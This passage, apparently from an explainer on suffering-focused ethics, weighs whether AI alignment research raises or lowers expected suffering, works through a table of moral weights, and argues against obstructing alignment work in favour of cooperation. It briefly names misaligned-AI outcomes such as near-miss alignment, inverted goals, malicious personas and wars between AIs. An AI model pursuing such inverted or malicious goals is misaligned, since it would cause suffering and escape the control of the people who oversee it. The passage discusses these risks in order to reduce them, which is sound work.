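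The Center for Reducing Suffering has instead worked on extending moral concern to more kinds of beings and on reducing political polarization, as Gloor noted in 2023. He thought values and culture might be easier to influence than AI, and campaigning on them requires less technical knowledge. But he noted that values and culture will have a lasting effect only if humanity stays in control of the future. So people who take this approach have a reason to want alignment to succeed, even if they leave the technical work to others.

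### How moral weights change the verdict

Even people who agree about the effects of alignment work may disagree about whether to support it. Adding happiness to the three-outcome model shows why. As before, suppose an alien goal leads to 1 unit of suffering, a near miss to 5 and full alignment to 0.5. Suppose they also lead to 0, 1 and 10 units of happiness, respectively. The table shows the value of the same research under two moral views. One weighs a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering equally, and the other counts suffering a hundred times as much. A positive total means the research makes the future better by that view.

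| What the research does | Change in suffering | Change in happiness | Total, equal weights | Total, suffering × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 3 points into near misses and 2 points on to full alignment | +0.03 | +0.21 | +0.18 | −2.79 |
| Moves 2 points into near misses and 3 points on to full alignment | −0.055 | +0.29 | +0.345 | +5.79 |

The views disagree only about the research that increases suffering. That research adds seven times as much happiness as suffering, so anyone who gives suffering more than seven times the weight of happiness would oppose it. If full alignment led to 1,000 units of happiness instead of 10, the threshold would be about 667 times. If it led to only 1 unit, even someone who weighed the two equally would see no net benefit.

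Gloor roughly defined a downside-focused view as one on which preventing extreme suffering matters at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much as creating the best possible happiness. These figures mean little without a common scale, and he noted that there seems to be no uniquely correct way to measure happiness against suffering. Some views reject such trade-offs altogether. DiGiovanni describes one on which no amount of good can make up for certain kinds of suffering, and another on which creating a happy life is at best neutral. People with such views judge alignment work almost entirely by its effect on suffering.

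### Why possible harm is no reason to obstruct

If it is unclear whether alignment research raises or lowers expected suffering, it is also unclear whether slowing the research would help, even on a strongly suffering-focused view. When a project might change expected suffering by anything from −5 to +5 units, so might preventing it. DiGiovanni argues more generally that an action that otherwise looks clearly good can stop looking that way if it prevents someone else's project whose value is unclear.

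Obstructing alignment work would also probably affect the wrong people. Researchers who worry about near misses might be persuaded that their work is dangerous and leave the field. Companies would continue trying to make their AIs do what customers want, with fewer people checking for the worst errors. Asking everyone to slow AI development is different because it could give alignment researchers more time to be careful.

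Even someone sure that alignment work increases suffering would have other people's interests to consider. Most people want to live and hope for a good future. Gloor argues that morality includes respect for others' goals as well as compassion, and that people who prioritize suffering should not increase the risk of extinction. In Gloor's view, they should give extra weight to projects that other moral views support and less to those that other views oppose.

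Cooperation also has practical advantages. DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying against space exploration to prevent suffering while another, hoping to build a great civilization, lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both groups have wasted money they could have spent on something acceptable to both. A campaign against alignment research would invite a similar counter-campaign.

That money would be better spent on preventing inverted goals, malicious personas and wars between AIs. Almost everyone who wants aligned AI also wants to avoid these problems, so work on them has few natural opponents. Much of it also needs help from AI companies, which would have little reason to cooperate with people trying to make alignment fail.
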